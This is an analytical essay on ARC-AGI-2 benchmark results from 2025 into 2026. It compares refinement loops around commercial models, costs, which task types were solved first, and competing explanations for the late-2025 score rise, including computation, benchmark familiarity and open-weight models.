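TechTalks also reports that Poetiq's system makes fewer than two requests per problem on average. If a request means one call to the model, this can't be true of the verified run, which cost $30.57 per problem. At Google's output price, that buys about 2.5 million tokens, or some 40 replies of the maximum length. The reported average may be for a cheaper version of the system, or for something other than model calls.

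Poetiq has published other results that ARC Prize did not verify. It reported that the same method brought Claude Opus 4.5 to about the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro, at around $60 per task. On 25 December it announced 75% with GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort, for under $8 per task. That score is from the public evaluation set (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025).

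Poetiq's earlier public score was about 60%, six points above its verified score. The gap isn't evidence of contamination, because the public run could also use GPT-5.1 and a six-point difference between two sets of 120 tasks is well within chance. It is still a reason not to compare the 75% score directly with verified scores. ARC Prize had not verified a score of 75% by early February 2026, when the highest score on its verified leaderboard was 72.9%, from Land's system.

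For GPT-5.2, at least, scores with and without Poetiq's loop can be compared on the same tasks. The AI company Symbolica (2026) lists the model's unaided score on the full public set as 53.3%, almost identical to its verified 52.9%. Poetiq's loop therefore added about 22 points.

### A separate place on the leaderboard

ARC Prize added a category called Model Refinements to its leaderboard in the last quarter of 2025 and listed Poetiq's system there. ARC Prize tests commercial models without surrounding software, whereas refinement systems have had extra help from people who knew what ARC tasks look like. It verifies a refinement system only if the developers publish the full solution and the system finishes within 12 hours.

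Without the separate category for these programs, readers can easily credit the model with gains that come from the software around it. For example, Land's paper compares its result with those of the "best standalone frontier models" and lists Gemini 3 Pro among them at 54.0%, which is apparently Poetiq's score.

ARC Prize noted that the refinement systems it had seen were built for one kind of problem. When a critic made the same point about Poetiq's ARC solver, Poetiq agreed but said the larger system behind the solver was meant for general use. The ARC scores can't show whether that system works on other kinds of problems.

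### What the gains cost

The table compares each system with the model it ran on. The last column shows the odds of solving a task with the loop divided by the odds without it.

| System and model | Test set | Score without and with the loop | Cost per task without and with the loop | Cost multiple | Odds multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, Grok 4 | Semi-private | 15.9% → 26.0% | $2.17 → $3.97 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
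| Berman, Grok 4 | Semi-private | 15.9% → 29.4% | $2.17 → $30.40 | 14 | 2.2 |
| Poetiq, Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31.1% → 54% | $0.81 → $30.57 | 38 | 2.6 |
| Poetiq, Claude Opus 4.5 | Poetiq's own report | 37.6% → about 54% | $2.20 → about $60 | 27 | about 1.9 |
| Poetiq, GPT-5.2 | Public | 53.3% → 75% | about $1.90 → under $8 | about 4 | 2.6 |

The Opus 4.5 baseline is its verified score, and the $1.90 for GPT-5.2 comes from its semi-private run.

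Berman's and Poetiq's verified gains, at 2.5 and 3.7 standard errors, are too large to attribute to chance. Pang's gain, at 1.9 standard errors, is slightly too small to rule out chance on a cautious calculation, but it is very probably real because Pang's system and plain Grok 4 were tested on the same tasks.

Higher spending did not reliably produce a larger gain. Each additional task that Pang's system solved cost about $18, compared with $130 for Poetiq's with Gemini 3 Pro and $209 for Berman's. With GPT-5.2, Poetiq's cost fell to at most $28, though Poetiq had also changed its prompt and code by then. Poetiq thought that extra-high effort was probably cheaper than high because the model reached correct answers sooner, which lets a loop that stops at the first good answer end earlier.

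### Does the revising help, or only the repetition?

A revision loop gives a model many attempts at a task, which would raise the score even without feedback on its mistakes. Berman's system generates 30 of its 40 sets of instructions before revising any. Berman doesn't report how many tasks the system had solved by that point.

Land tried iterative refinement and found it made results worse. A model that sees an earlier attempt tends to stay close to it, so the candidates become more alike, and a mistake in the first idea can carry over to all of them. Land's system instead generates up to 29 candidates independently, from text, images and code, and relies on judging to choose among them. It scored a verified 72.9% at a cost of $38.99 per task.

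There is also decent evidence that revision helps. On 40 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, Pang found that showing the model its failed examples and the differences in output significantly improved results. Qiu and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback and attribute most of their gain to a detailed record of how the program reached its answer. Reporting only that the program had failed helped much less. Perhaps revision helps when the feedback identifies the faulty step and does harm when the feedback is only an instruction to try again. Nobody has separated these two effects for the three 2025 systems.

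### ARC Prize's prediction, and GPT-5.2 a week later

In its December review, ARC Prize called it an important new finding that outside developers could make the latest commercial models more reliable by adding refinement loops. The finding was less new than this suggests, given Greenblatt and Berman's work with 2024 models. ARC Prize also expected general improvements of this sort to move "behind the API", the interface through which customers send requests to a company's model. The company would then do the checking and revising itself, and customers would see only the improved answer.

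Six days after that review, OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Without an outside loop, it came within about a point of Poetiq's score at a sixteenth of the cost. GPT-5.2 Pro matched Poetiq's score at about half the cost.

The scores can't show that the prediction came true, although it appears to have done so almost at once. OpenAI has not said that GPT-5.2 runs anything like a refinement loop, but the model's chain of reasoning may well contain proposals, checks and corrections, as other models' chains do. Chollet and colleagues give an example from QwQ 32B, a small model, which proposes that each row is copied three times, then checks how the third output row fits. If a model that small already corrected itself, self-correction alone can't account for GPT-5.2's score. GPT-5.2 must also be better at correcting itself or at finding the rule in the first place.

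*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, describes one way to build a revision loop into a model through training. Their system, SOAR, searches for programs and then trains the model on its own attempts, so the model searches better in the next round. Even a failed program is useful for training, because it correctly solves a different puzzle, the one whose outputs it produces. SOAR solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test set. It is unknown whether OpenAI did anything comparable.

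Poetiq's December result is a better test of the prediction than GPT-5.2's own score. If GPT-5.2 already did internally what the outside loop does, adding the loop should have gained little. The loop multiplied the odds of success by 2.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison mixes a public score with a verified one, and Poetiq had adjusted its solver in between, but it suggests that an outside loop could still improve results after OpenAI had improved the model.

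Loops run outside the model continued to raise scores in 2026, especially for cheaper models. The AI company Imbue (2026) ran the same evolutionary loop, with the same prompts, on several models. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 34.0% to 61.4% at $2.42 per task, and Kimi K2.5, a model with freely downloadable weights, rose from 12.1% to 34.0% at $2.67. With the loop, Gemini 3 Flash beat the score that GPT-5.2 had reached alone in December 2025, at a similar price.

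The best models now solve nearly every ARC-AGI-2 task alone, which leaves the top systems little to gain on this benchmark. Qiu and colleagues reached 98.3% on the public set with a loop around OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The surrounding software still matters a lot on ARC-AGI-3, where a system plays unfamiliar games instead of answering once. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which lets it carry forward its own notes. It scored 99.9% and cost less with OpenAI's features, which preserve its reasoning between requests and condense long histories. This is closer to what ARC Prize predicted, since OpenAI now supplies software that outsiders used to build.

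## Which kinds of task were solved first

No study has established the order in which models first solved the different kinds of ARC-AGI-2 task. Official scores come from hidden tasks, so outsiders can see how many tasks a model solved but not which ones. Only results on the 120 public tasks can show which tasks a model solved, and those tasks are not officially labeled by the kind of rule they use.

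A study could use the outputs and individual task scores that ARC Prize publishes for each model on the public tasks, along with its data on human performance. A program can count the cells in a grid, but people would have to judge how many rules each task combines. The study would also have to use models from 2025, because the best current ones solve nearly all the tasks, so their scores wouldn't show which are harder.

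The evidence so far consists of a few named tasks, one detailed set of results from December 2025, and several experiments on ARC-AGI-1 and similar puzzles. All the named tasks are public, so models may have seen them in training.

### The starting point in March 2025

When ARC-AGI-2 launched, ARC Prize found that reasoning models could handle a single global rule but struggled with interacting rules, symbols with assigned meanings, and rules that changed with context. On the context tasks, models tended to focus on surface patterns and miss the principle that determined which rule applied. ARC Prize illustrated each weakness with a public task that no leading reasoning model had solved.

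This is a fair description of what the models got wrong, but weak evidence about why. The best estimated score at the time was 4%, so even the strongest model failed about 115 of every 120 tasks. With that many failures, any feature common in ARC-AGI-2 would appear among them, and the designers had included these three on purpose. Showing that symbols in particular caused trouble would require evidence that models solved tasks with symbols less often than tasks without them, but they solved too few of either to compare.

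### The launch examples in December 2025

By December, at least one system could solve most of these examples. Land's system collected up to 29 answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and a judging model picked two of them. The system solved 128 of the 167 public test grids, and Land's paper lists every one it failed.

| Task | Weakness it illustrated in March | Result in December |
|---|---|---|
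| e3721c99 | Symbols with an assigned meaning | Solved the first test grid, failed the second |
| cbebaa4b | Interacting rules | Solved |
| b5ca7ac4 | Rules that depend on context | Solved |

At least one of the 29 answers to the second grid of e3721c99 was correct, but the judging model didn't choose a correct one. So by the end of the year, the models had produced a correct answer to every test grid in all three tasks.

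Task 898e7135, the technical report's example of several rules applied at once, is also absent from the list of failures. Its absence is informative only if the task is in the public evaluation set, and the report doesn't state whether it is.

These results don't show which model solved each task first. Land's system pools three models released within a month of each other, and an earlier model such as GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 might already have solved some of the examples. The record shows only that the examples were first solved sometime between late March and December.

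ARC Prize had chosen these three tasks to show what models could not do, but nine months later they were about as hard for Land's system as the average task. It completely solved two of the three, and 86 of the 120 public tasks (72%). Familiarity may have helped, since the three were probably the most widely discussed tasks in the set.

### What was still unsolved

The 39 test grids that Land's system failed are the best available guide to which tasks were solved last. On 21 of them, none of the 29 answers was right. On 17, the models produced a correct answer but the judging model did not select it. On the remaining grid, the system stopped early because its first eight answers agreed.

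Land thinks that many of the 21 tasks require long chains of steps, each depending on the one before. In task 3dc255db, for example, the grids contain shapes that a person might see as spaceships with coloured particles inside. The solver has to recognise the ships, separate the inside from the outside, work out which end is the front, and move the particles to the nose. In task 88e364bc, a legend gives directions of movement, and the solver must simulate the movement in several areas while respecting borders and colours.

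Many of the 17 passed-over answers seem to have a different cause. In task 36a08778, the demonstrations show something like water flowing downward, and the second test grid adds walls that block it. Most of the answers did not account for the walls, and the judging model chose one of those. In task 88bcf3b4, the demonstrations have one rope-like object moving in one direction, while the second test grid has several moving in different directions.

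The grid on which the system stopped early is similar. It comes from task dbff022c, which Land calls relatively simple. The task has a legend that matches symbols to colours, and in the test grid the legend has to be read in the opposite direction. All eight answers used the original direction. Land considers the difficulty arguably artificial, because the demonstrations don't make clear which reading is right.

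Even some tasks that the system solved depended on a small detail. In task dfadab01, most answers applied the main rule, which stamps a pattern at marked places, but they differed in how they handled a stamp that would run over the edge of the grid. Twelve answers gave one wrong output, eight gave another, and only one was correct.

Most of the tasks on Land's list have since been solved. In 2026, Qiu and colleagues scored 98.3% on the same 120 tasks, the equivalent of failing about two.

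### Did tasks with fewer rules come first?

On one account, models first solved tasks with one rule and then tasks that combine several. ARC Prize's observations at launch and Land's examples of long chains fit this account. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that the average task takes 1.3 steps in ARC-AGI-1 and 2.7 in ARC-AGI-2, and that systems fail beyond two or three steps.

The average scores can't show that the extra steps made ARC-AGI-2 harder, because its tasks also have larger grids and more objects, and either could have lowered the scores. If models were limited to two or three steps in 2025, the best ones no longer are, since they now solve almost every task.

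Land describes the steps in three of the failed tasks but doesn't count the steps in the tasks that the system solved. If many of those also take four steps, the number of steps does little to explain the failures. Land also described the steps after the results were known, and it is easy to find several steps in a task once you know that every model failed it.

*A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) claims definitive evidence that models fail at combining rules. It describes training a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, and testing it on ARC-AGI-2. The network got 89.4% of cells right but only 0.34% of whole grids. On synthetic puzzles it had got fewer cells right, 71.6%, but more whole grids, 2.34%. The paper concludes that the network had learned the simple patterns but couldn't combine them.

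A high share of correct cells doesn't support that conclusion. In the hole-counting puzzle from the first section, a program that uses the wrong rule still gets 88% of the cells right, because most of the grid is background or stays the same. The same is true of many ARC-AGI-2 tasks. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* finds that the output has the same dimensions as the input in about 70% of the public evaluation pairs, so a network can often get a high share of cells right by copying most of the input, without having found any part of the rule.

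The models' mistakes provide better evidence. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) collected ten answers from each of several configurations of two reasoning models on 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, then searched for programs that would produce the wrong answers. These programs tended to be shorter than those for correct answers, so the models had usually applied a rule that was too simple. This tendency was stronger in lower-scoring configurations.

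This fits the idea that models lose track of part of a complicated rule. If they had mostly misread the grids, their answers would probably contain stray errors, which take a longer program to reproduce, not a shorter one. In Land's run, the popular answer to 36a08778 similarly left out the walls. But the study used ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and it shows how models fail rather than which tasks they solve first.

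### Or tasks with smaller grids?

The competing explanation is that models had trouble reading the grids. A language model usually receives a grid as a line of numbers, and Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) suggest that this flattening hides some of the grid's features. If so, a larger grid would be harder even if its rule were no more complicated. ARC-AGI-2 grids are fairly large, with a median of 361 input cells in the public evaluation set, the size of a 19-by-19 grid.

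The most direct test of whether grid size affects difficulty is to enlarge a task without changing its rule. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the blogger anokas enlarged some ARC-AGI-1 tasks that OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini had solved, and the model failed the enlarged copies. Anokas also found that o3 did worse on larger grids across ARC-AGI-1.

The tasks with larger grids probably did not have harder rules, at least for people. To check this, anokas used human success rates on the same tasks, from a study that tested each task on about ten online workers. People did no worse on larger grids, and o3 did better than the average person on small ones. But o1-mini was a weak model even by the standards of early 2025, and its trouble with enlarged copies may not have carried over to GPT-5.2.

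Land compared nine ways of writing the grids as text, and a poor choice lowered performance by roughly 10%. The rules were the same in every format, which suggests that the loss came from how easily the model could read and write the grids. The best format, plain rows of comma-separated numbers, had a bigger advantage on larger grids.

Other results suggest that size explains only a small part of the difficulty. *BDH-CQ* (2026) tested a specialised model on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and checked whether grid size or the number of colours, objects or demonstrations predicted success. Grid size was the best single predictor, but its pseudo-R² was only 0.072, on a scale where 0 means a predictor is no help and values near 1 mean it predicts almost every result. On a second set of generated puzzles, it was 0.010. The number of objects was an even weaker predictor. However, the specialised model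 may have had less trouble reading grids than a general language model would.

Land's system showed the models pictures of the grids, which should have solved most of the remaining tasks if flattening the grids into text were the main obstacle. For each of the 130 test grids on which the system produced all 29 answers, 10 came from pictures, 8 from text and 11 from programs that the models wrote.

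| Comparison on 130 test grids | Grids solved |
|---|---|
| By pictures but not text | 17 |
| By text but not pictures | 13 |
| By programs but not text | 18 |
| By text but not programs | 7 |
| Only by pictures | 6 |
| Only by programs | 7 |
| Only by text | 2 |

Pictures helped on some tasks and hurt on almost as many. On a6f40cea, which involves something like a magnifying lens, seven of the ten answers from pictures were right, compared with one of eight from text and none of the 11 programs. Only programs solved 13e47133, which requires tracing a boundary. Pictures did slightly better than text overall, but that could be because they had two more attempts.

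Perception may still cause some failures, because models also misread pictures. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) split the work into two steps. A model first described each image in words, without seeing the others, and a model then looked for the rule using only the descriptions. Based on this and a manual check of the models' reasoning, the paper attributes about 80% of failures to misperception. That figure can't be applied to ARC-AGI-2 scores, because the paper used three sets of simpler visual puzzles and gave the models images, whereas ARC Prize's standard test uses text.

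### Same rule, different result

Land's results include a small test of both accounts. In 11 tasks, the system solved at least one test grid and failed another. The test grids in a task follow the same rule, so the number of rules can't easily explain the difference.

Grid size might explain the failure in e3721c99. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) reproduces the second test pair, which the system failed. The pair's grids are 30 by 30, the maximum size, and have 2.5 times the median number of cells. In 36a08778 and 88bcf3b4, the failed grid contained something not shown in the demonstrations, which neither account predicts. Chance must also play a part, since a model that solves a task half the time will often get one grid right and the other wrong.

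The available evidence suggests that both rule complexity and grid size made tasks harder, but it doesn't strongly favour either explanation. It also suggests that by December, much of the remaining difficulty came from ambiguity about how a rule applied to a new situation. Separating the effects of complexity and size would require comparing tasks with grids of the same size but different numbers of rules, and nobody seems to have done this for the 2025 models.

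### Did the older tasks come first?

Some evaluation tasks are older than ARC-AGI-2, and it would be natural for models to solve these first. Chollet and colleagues kept tasks that were already public in the public set and put new ones mainly in the hidden sets. If the older tasks were much easier for models, scores should be higher on the public set than on the hidden sets.

GPT-5.2 scored almost the same on the public and semi-private sets, so there is no sign of this by December, though chance could hide a moderate advantage. Earlier models may have been different. In May, o3 at medium effort scored 3.0%, or about four tasks. Most of those could have been old ones, and nobody outside ARC Prize would be able to tell.

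### Did models find the same tasks hard as people did?

On ARC-AGI-1, o3 struggled with large grids, but people did not. *Synthesizing symbolic models* also found that people and models made different kinds of mistakes. On 56 tasks where people and every model configuration had made errors, a classifier could tell human errors from model errors to some degree. It was more successful with the weaker models, so the mistakes of stronger models look more like those of people.

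For ARC-AGI-2, a comparison would be less conclusive than it sounds. About nine or ten people attempted each task on average, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*. If two-thirds of people can solve a task, the success rate among nine of them has a standard error of

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 9) = 16 percentage points

Two equally hard tasks could easily differ by 20 points. Even if exactly the same tasks were hard for models and people, the two difficulty rankings would agree only loosely.

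The designers' selection of tasks makes this worse. They moved tasks that most people solved easily into the training set and dropped those that fewer than two people solved. The remaining evaluation tasks vary less in difficulty for people, so there is less of a human difficulty ranking to compare with the models' results.

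## Explanations for the late-2025 rise

The table lists the best ARC-AGI-2 scores of 2025 in date order. All but one are from the semi-private set. The exception is the score of NVARC, the winner of the offline Kaggle competition, which was tested on the private set.

| Date in 2025 | System | Type | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | o3-preview | Single model (estimate) | about 4% | $200 (provisional) |
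| 5 June | Claude Opus 4 | Single model | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| 9 July | Grok 4 | Single model | 15.9% | $2.17 |
| September | Pang, with Grok 4 | Refinement system | 26.0% | $3.97 |
| September | Berman, with Grok 4 | Refinement system | 29.4% | $30.40 |
| October | GPT-5 Pro | Single model | about 18% | about $7 |
| 3 November | NVARC | Offline competition entry | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | Single model | 31.1% | $0.81 |
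| 18 November | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Single model (preview, with code execution) | 45.1% | about $77 |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | Single model | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| By 5 December | Poetiq, with Gemini 3 Pro | Refinement system | 54% | $30.57 |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 | Single model | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 Pro | Single model | 54.2% | $15.72 |

The best score for a single model rose from about 18% to 54% in just over three weeks. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model in that time that scored more than twice as high as the company's earlier ones, so a technique known to only one of them can't explain the rise. The models may have become better at general reasoning, used more computation on each task, or been trained on more puzzles like ARC's. Vahdati and colleagues say they can't determine whether higher scores reflect better reasoning or contamination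 and tuning to the benchmark. Scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but other evidence narrows them down.

### How much extra computation explains

o3's own results give a rough idea of what longer reasoning is worth. Between medium and high effort, o3 wrote about 65% more tokens, and its odds of solving a task rose 2.2-fold. GPT-5.2 wrote about 31% more tokens than o3 did at high effort. If length had the same effect there, it would multiply the odds by about 1.5. The odds actually rose 16-fold. The estimate for o3 rests on a handful of solved tasks, but squaring the effect of length would still give a factor of only 2.4.

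Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, provides a larger sample of solved tasks. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports that ARC Prize measured it at 22.8% with low reasoning effort and 42.4% with extra-high effort. Longer reasoning can therefore nearly double a score, but the rise from o3 to GPT-5.2 was eightfold.

On ARC-AGI-1, models reached the same score with less computation. The *Addendum* points out that Gemini 3 Pro matched o3-preview's 75% for $0.49 per task instead of $200. The $200 figure is based on a provisional price, but token use also fell, from 335,000 to about 41,000 per task.

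Spending partly explains the scores in the table. Deep Think and Poetiq's system both used Gemini 3 Pro. Deep Think scored 14 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro alone at 95 times the cost, and Poetiq's system scored 23 points higher at 38 times the cost. Until GPT-5.2 came out, the highest scores depended heavily on computation.

These figures exclude training compute, which xAI said it had increased more than tenfold for Grok 4. More training may well have caused much of the rise, but it would have done so by making the models better at reasoning or more familiar with the puzzles.

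### Why a steady improvement can look like a jump

ARC-AGI-2 magnifies differences between strong models. Suppose that one of its tasks takes k pieces of work in a row, each about as hard as a whole ARC-AGI-1 task. A model that solves a share p₁ of ARC-AGI-1 would then solve a share

p₂ = p₁ᵏ

of ARC-AGI-2. o3's scores of 60.8% and 6.5% give k = 5.5. The table uses that value to predict the scores of later models.

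| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | Predicted ARC-AGI-2 | Actual ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 65.7% | 10% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 72.8% | 17% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 21% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 29% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (extra-high) | 86.2% | 44% | 52.9% |

The formula fits GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 almost exactly, and it comes within a point for o4-mini, o3-pro and GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5.2 scored 13 points higher than GPT-5.1 on ARC-AGI-1, from which the formula predicts a 27-point gain on ARC-AGI-2. The actual gain was 35 points, so most of OpenAI's jump could be expected from its progress on ARC-AGI-1.

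Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored 8 to 11 points higher than predicted. Each difference is under 1.5 standard errors once the sampling error of the ARC-AGI-1 score is included. But all three differences are positive, which may be weak evidence that something improved performance on ARC-AGI-2 in particular.

The formula fails for weak models. It predicts 0.3% for Opus 4, which scored 8.6%, presumably because a few ARC-AGI-2 tasks are much easier than the rest. It also doesn't explain why ARC-AGI-1 scores rose. Better reasoning or practice on grid puzzles would raise both scores.

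### Overfitting without seeing the test

In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. ARC Prize relied on hidden test sets because they expose this. In its review of the year, ARC Prize argued that reasoning models had weakened this protection because they can adapt what they learned in training to somewhat different tasks. If the public and hidden tasks come from the same distribution, with the same mix of ideas and styles, a model trained heavily on tasks like the public ones has to adapt very little to solve the hidden ones. Its score therefore rises without any training on the hidden tasks themselves.

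Every ARC-AGI-2 task has its own rule, but practice can still help because the tasks share design features. In e3721c99, the puzzle about counting holes, the models of March 2025 never treated the rectangles as a key. A model that has practised on many puzzles with keys has learned to look for one, even if each new key takes a different form.

ARC-AGI-2's designers had matched the evaluation sets so that scores on them would be similar. This makes comparing those scores, the usual check for contamination, much less useful. GPT-5.2's nearly identical scores on the public and semi-private sets are decent evidence that it had not memorised many public answers. But practice on similar puzzles would raise both scores equally, so the comparison can't detect it.

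ARC Prize believed that this kind of overfitting was happening on both benchmarks. It could not tell whether the companies had caused it by accident or on purpose.

### The colour names

ARC Prize cites as evidence a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The prompt contained grids of integers and did not mention ARC or any colours. In ARC's usual display, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

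The model is unlikely to have got both colours right by luck, since picking two of the ten colours at random would succeed one time in 90. It also wasn't using the other common numbering, the standard codes for coloured text on computer terminals, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. So the underlying model had almost certainly been trained on ARC data, and it recognised the format from the numbers alone.

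A model could learn ARC's colour key from ordinary web text because the key appears in public code, so the line doesn't show that anyone at Google set out to train on ARC puzzles. It also doesn't show how much familiarity with ARC raised the score. Knowing that 3 is green helps little with a puzzle in which colours are arbitrary labels, but a model that knows the colours may have learned more useful things from the same material. Chollet and colleagues think this familiarity helps models solve ARC tasks but say they can't measure the effect.

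ARC-AGI-1 has been public since 2019, so the models that scored in single digits may have learned the colours too. Familiarity with them can explain the rise only if it grew during 2025 or if the newer models made better use of it.

Developers' statements about training do not settle what caused the rise. o3-preview was trained on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but scored only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, so such training was not enough by itself. Anthropic reported that the only ARC puzzles it used to train Opus 4.5 were from ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.2 and Google's disclosures about Gemini 3 Pro left open which ARC puzzles, if any, were used.

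### Replacing the digits

If familiarity with the number format helps models, they should be less accurate on the same puzzles when the numbers are replaced with other symbols. However, a drop in accuracy could have other causes, because models sometimes use the digits themselves to solve a puzzle.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles, and asked each model to state its rule. Some of the rules relied on the order of the numbers that stand for colours, which has no meaning in the puzzles. One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. This worked on the demonstrations but failed on the test. In another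 puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the rarest numbers and returned the second smallest of them, which happened to be right.

Symbols with no natural order would rule out such shortcuts. They may also be harder for a model to read and copy, since a poor text format lowered performance by roughly 10% in Land's tests.

A cleaner experiment would shuffle the digits 1 to 9 among themselves. The text would keep the same format, but the colours would no longer match the ones ARC's designers chose. The experiment would need to test both GPT-5.2 and an older model such as o3. If both lost the same proportion of their accuracy, reliance on the usual digits could not explain why GPT-5.2 scored eight times as high as the older model.

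### What puzzle training can do by itself

Specialised systems can score points on ARC-AGI-2 without any general ability. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the 2025 competition's first paper prize, has only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and learned from ARC data alone. It drafts an answer and revises it up to 16 times. It scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2, close to Claude Opus 4's result. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and trains only on the task it is solving, scored 4%. It looks for the shortest description that reproduces the task's grids.

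*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that uses built-in pattern detectors, but no neural networks, to search for short rules. It solved 13.3% of the public tasks in about 30 seconds of processor time each, a higher score than GPT-5's 9.9% on the semi-private set. Icecuber, a search program from 2020, scored 1.6%.

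By the end of 2026, such systems had improved further. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%. A score in the thirties is therefore not proof of general reasoning by itself. However, Gemini 3 Pro did not necessarily get its score the same way, since it can do many other things.

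However, training on more puzzles doesn't always raise the score. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes further training of NVARC's network, which averaged 29.0% on the semi-private set as released. Training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised the average to 31.7%, but training on those tasks plus 95,993 synthetic puzzles gave 28.6%. These differences are small, given that repeated runs of the same system vary by about two points, but the synthetic puzzles clearly brought no large gain.

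They also differed from ARC's in that their input grids were about twice as large, and the output kept the shape of the input in only 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. If practice helps mainly when it closely resembles the test, that would be consistent with ARC Prize's argument. But NVARC's network had already trained on 3.26 million puzzle samples, so it may have had little left to learn from more of them.

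### Signs of better reasoning elsewhere

Some people took the early scores as evidence about reasoning in general. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the benchmark as a reminder that frontier models struggle with relatively simple problems. By the same reasoning, a score of 54% would be evidence of improvement, unless models were trained more on similar puzzles in the meantime.

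Reasoning systems also showed improvement on tasks that practice on coloured grids would hardly help with. In 2025, they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. Google's results in those contests came in July and September, when the single-model record on ARC-AGI-2 was still about 16%. Google has said that Gemini 3 Deep Think builds on the systems that competed, so part of the November jump probably came from abilities the company had developed months before.

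Chollet and colleagues conclude more narrowly from these successes that how well a model reasons about a subject depends on how much it knows about it. They think human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. This overstates the contrast, because people also reason better about subjects they know. But the account explains how two of the causes could work together. Training could teach a model the typical elements of ARC puzzles, and better reasoning could let it combine them in new ways. If so, the rise can't be divided into a fixed share for each cause.

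### The lag of open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had the same public ARC tasks as everyone else. If those tasks had been enough to produce the late-2025 rise, open-weight models should have caught up quickly.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 11.8% in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 had already reached 52.9%. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 22.8% in June. The formula above predicts 24% for a model with GLM-5.2's ARC-AGI-1 score of 77%, so its result does not suggest a special weakness on ARC-AGI-2. About seven months after GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were released, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than both on ARC-AGI-1 and between them on ARC-AGI-2.

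Then the gap narrowed quickly, as ARC Prize's results page shows.

| Date in 2026 | Open-weight model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Inkling | 79.5% | 36.5% |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 60.4% |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5% | 42.4% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% |

Kimi K3 passed GPT-5.2's score seven months after GPT-5.2 came out. Qwen3.8-27B, which has only 27 billion parameters, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 at $0.45 per task, about a fifth of Opus 4.5's cost. Such scores therefore did not require a very large model.

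Rival companies' lag behind the leaders counts against the idea that public ARC tasks were enough to produce the rise. The lag fits both better general training and large private collections of ARC-like puzzles, because the leading companies could have had either one first. Their rivals may also have had less computing power for training.

DeepSeek's model scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which is some evidence that ability on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was partly specific to their format. A general skill at working out new rules should have carried over better, though ARC-AGI-3 also tests exploration and memory, which ARC-AGI-2 doesn't.

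### The offline competition

Developers could not have collected the Kaggle competition's private tasks, because those tasks never reach a company's servers. Entrants get feedback while the contest runs, and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports 189 scored runs by one team in 2026, but that feedback comes from the semi-private tasks.

NVARC won in 2025 with 24.03%, ahead of the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. All three teams used test-time training, which trains the network again on each new task's demonstrations before it answers. NVARC's members were NVIDIA researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget. NVIDIA says their fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model outperformed far larger and more expensive ones, which was true of the commercial models released before 18 November.

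The 2026 results, which the foundation released on 4 December, were much higher. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private tasks. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% and all the winning solutions are open source and run offline. Chen also received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize for the win, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

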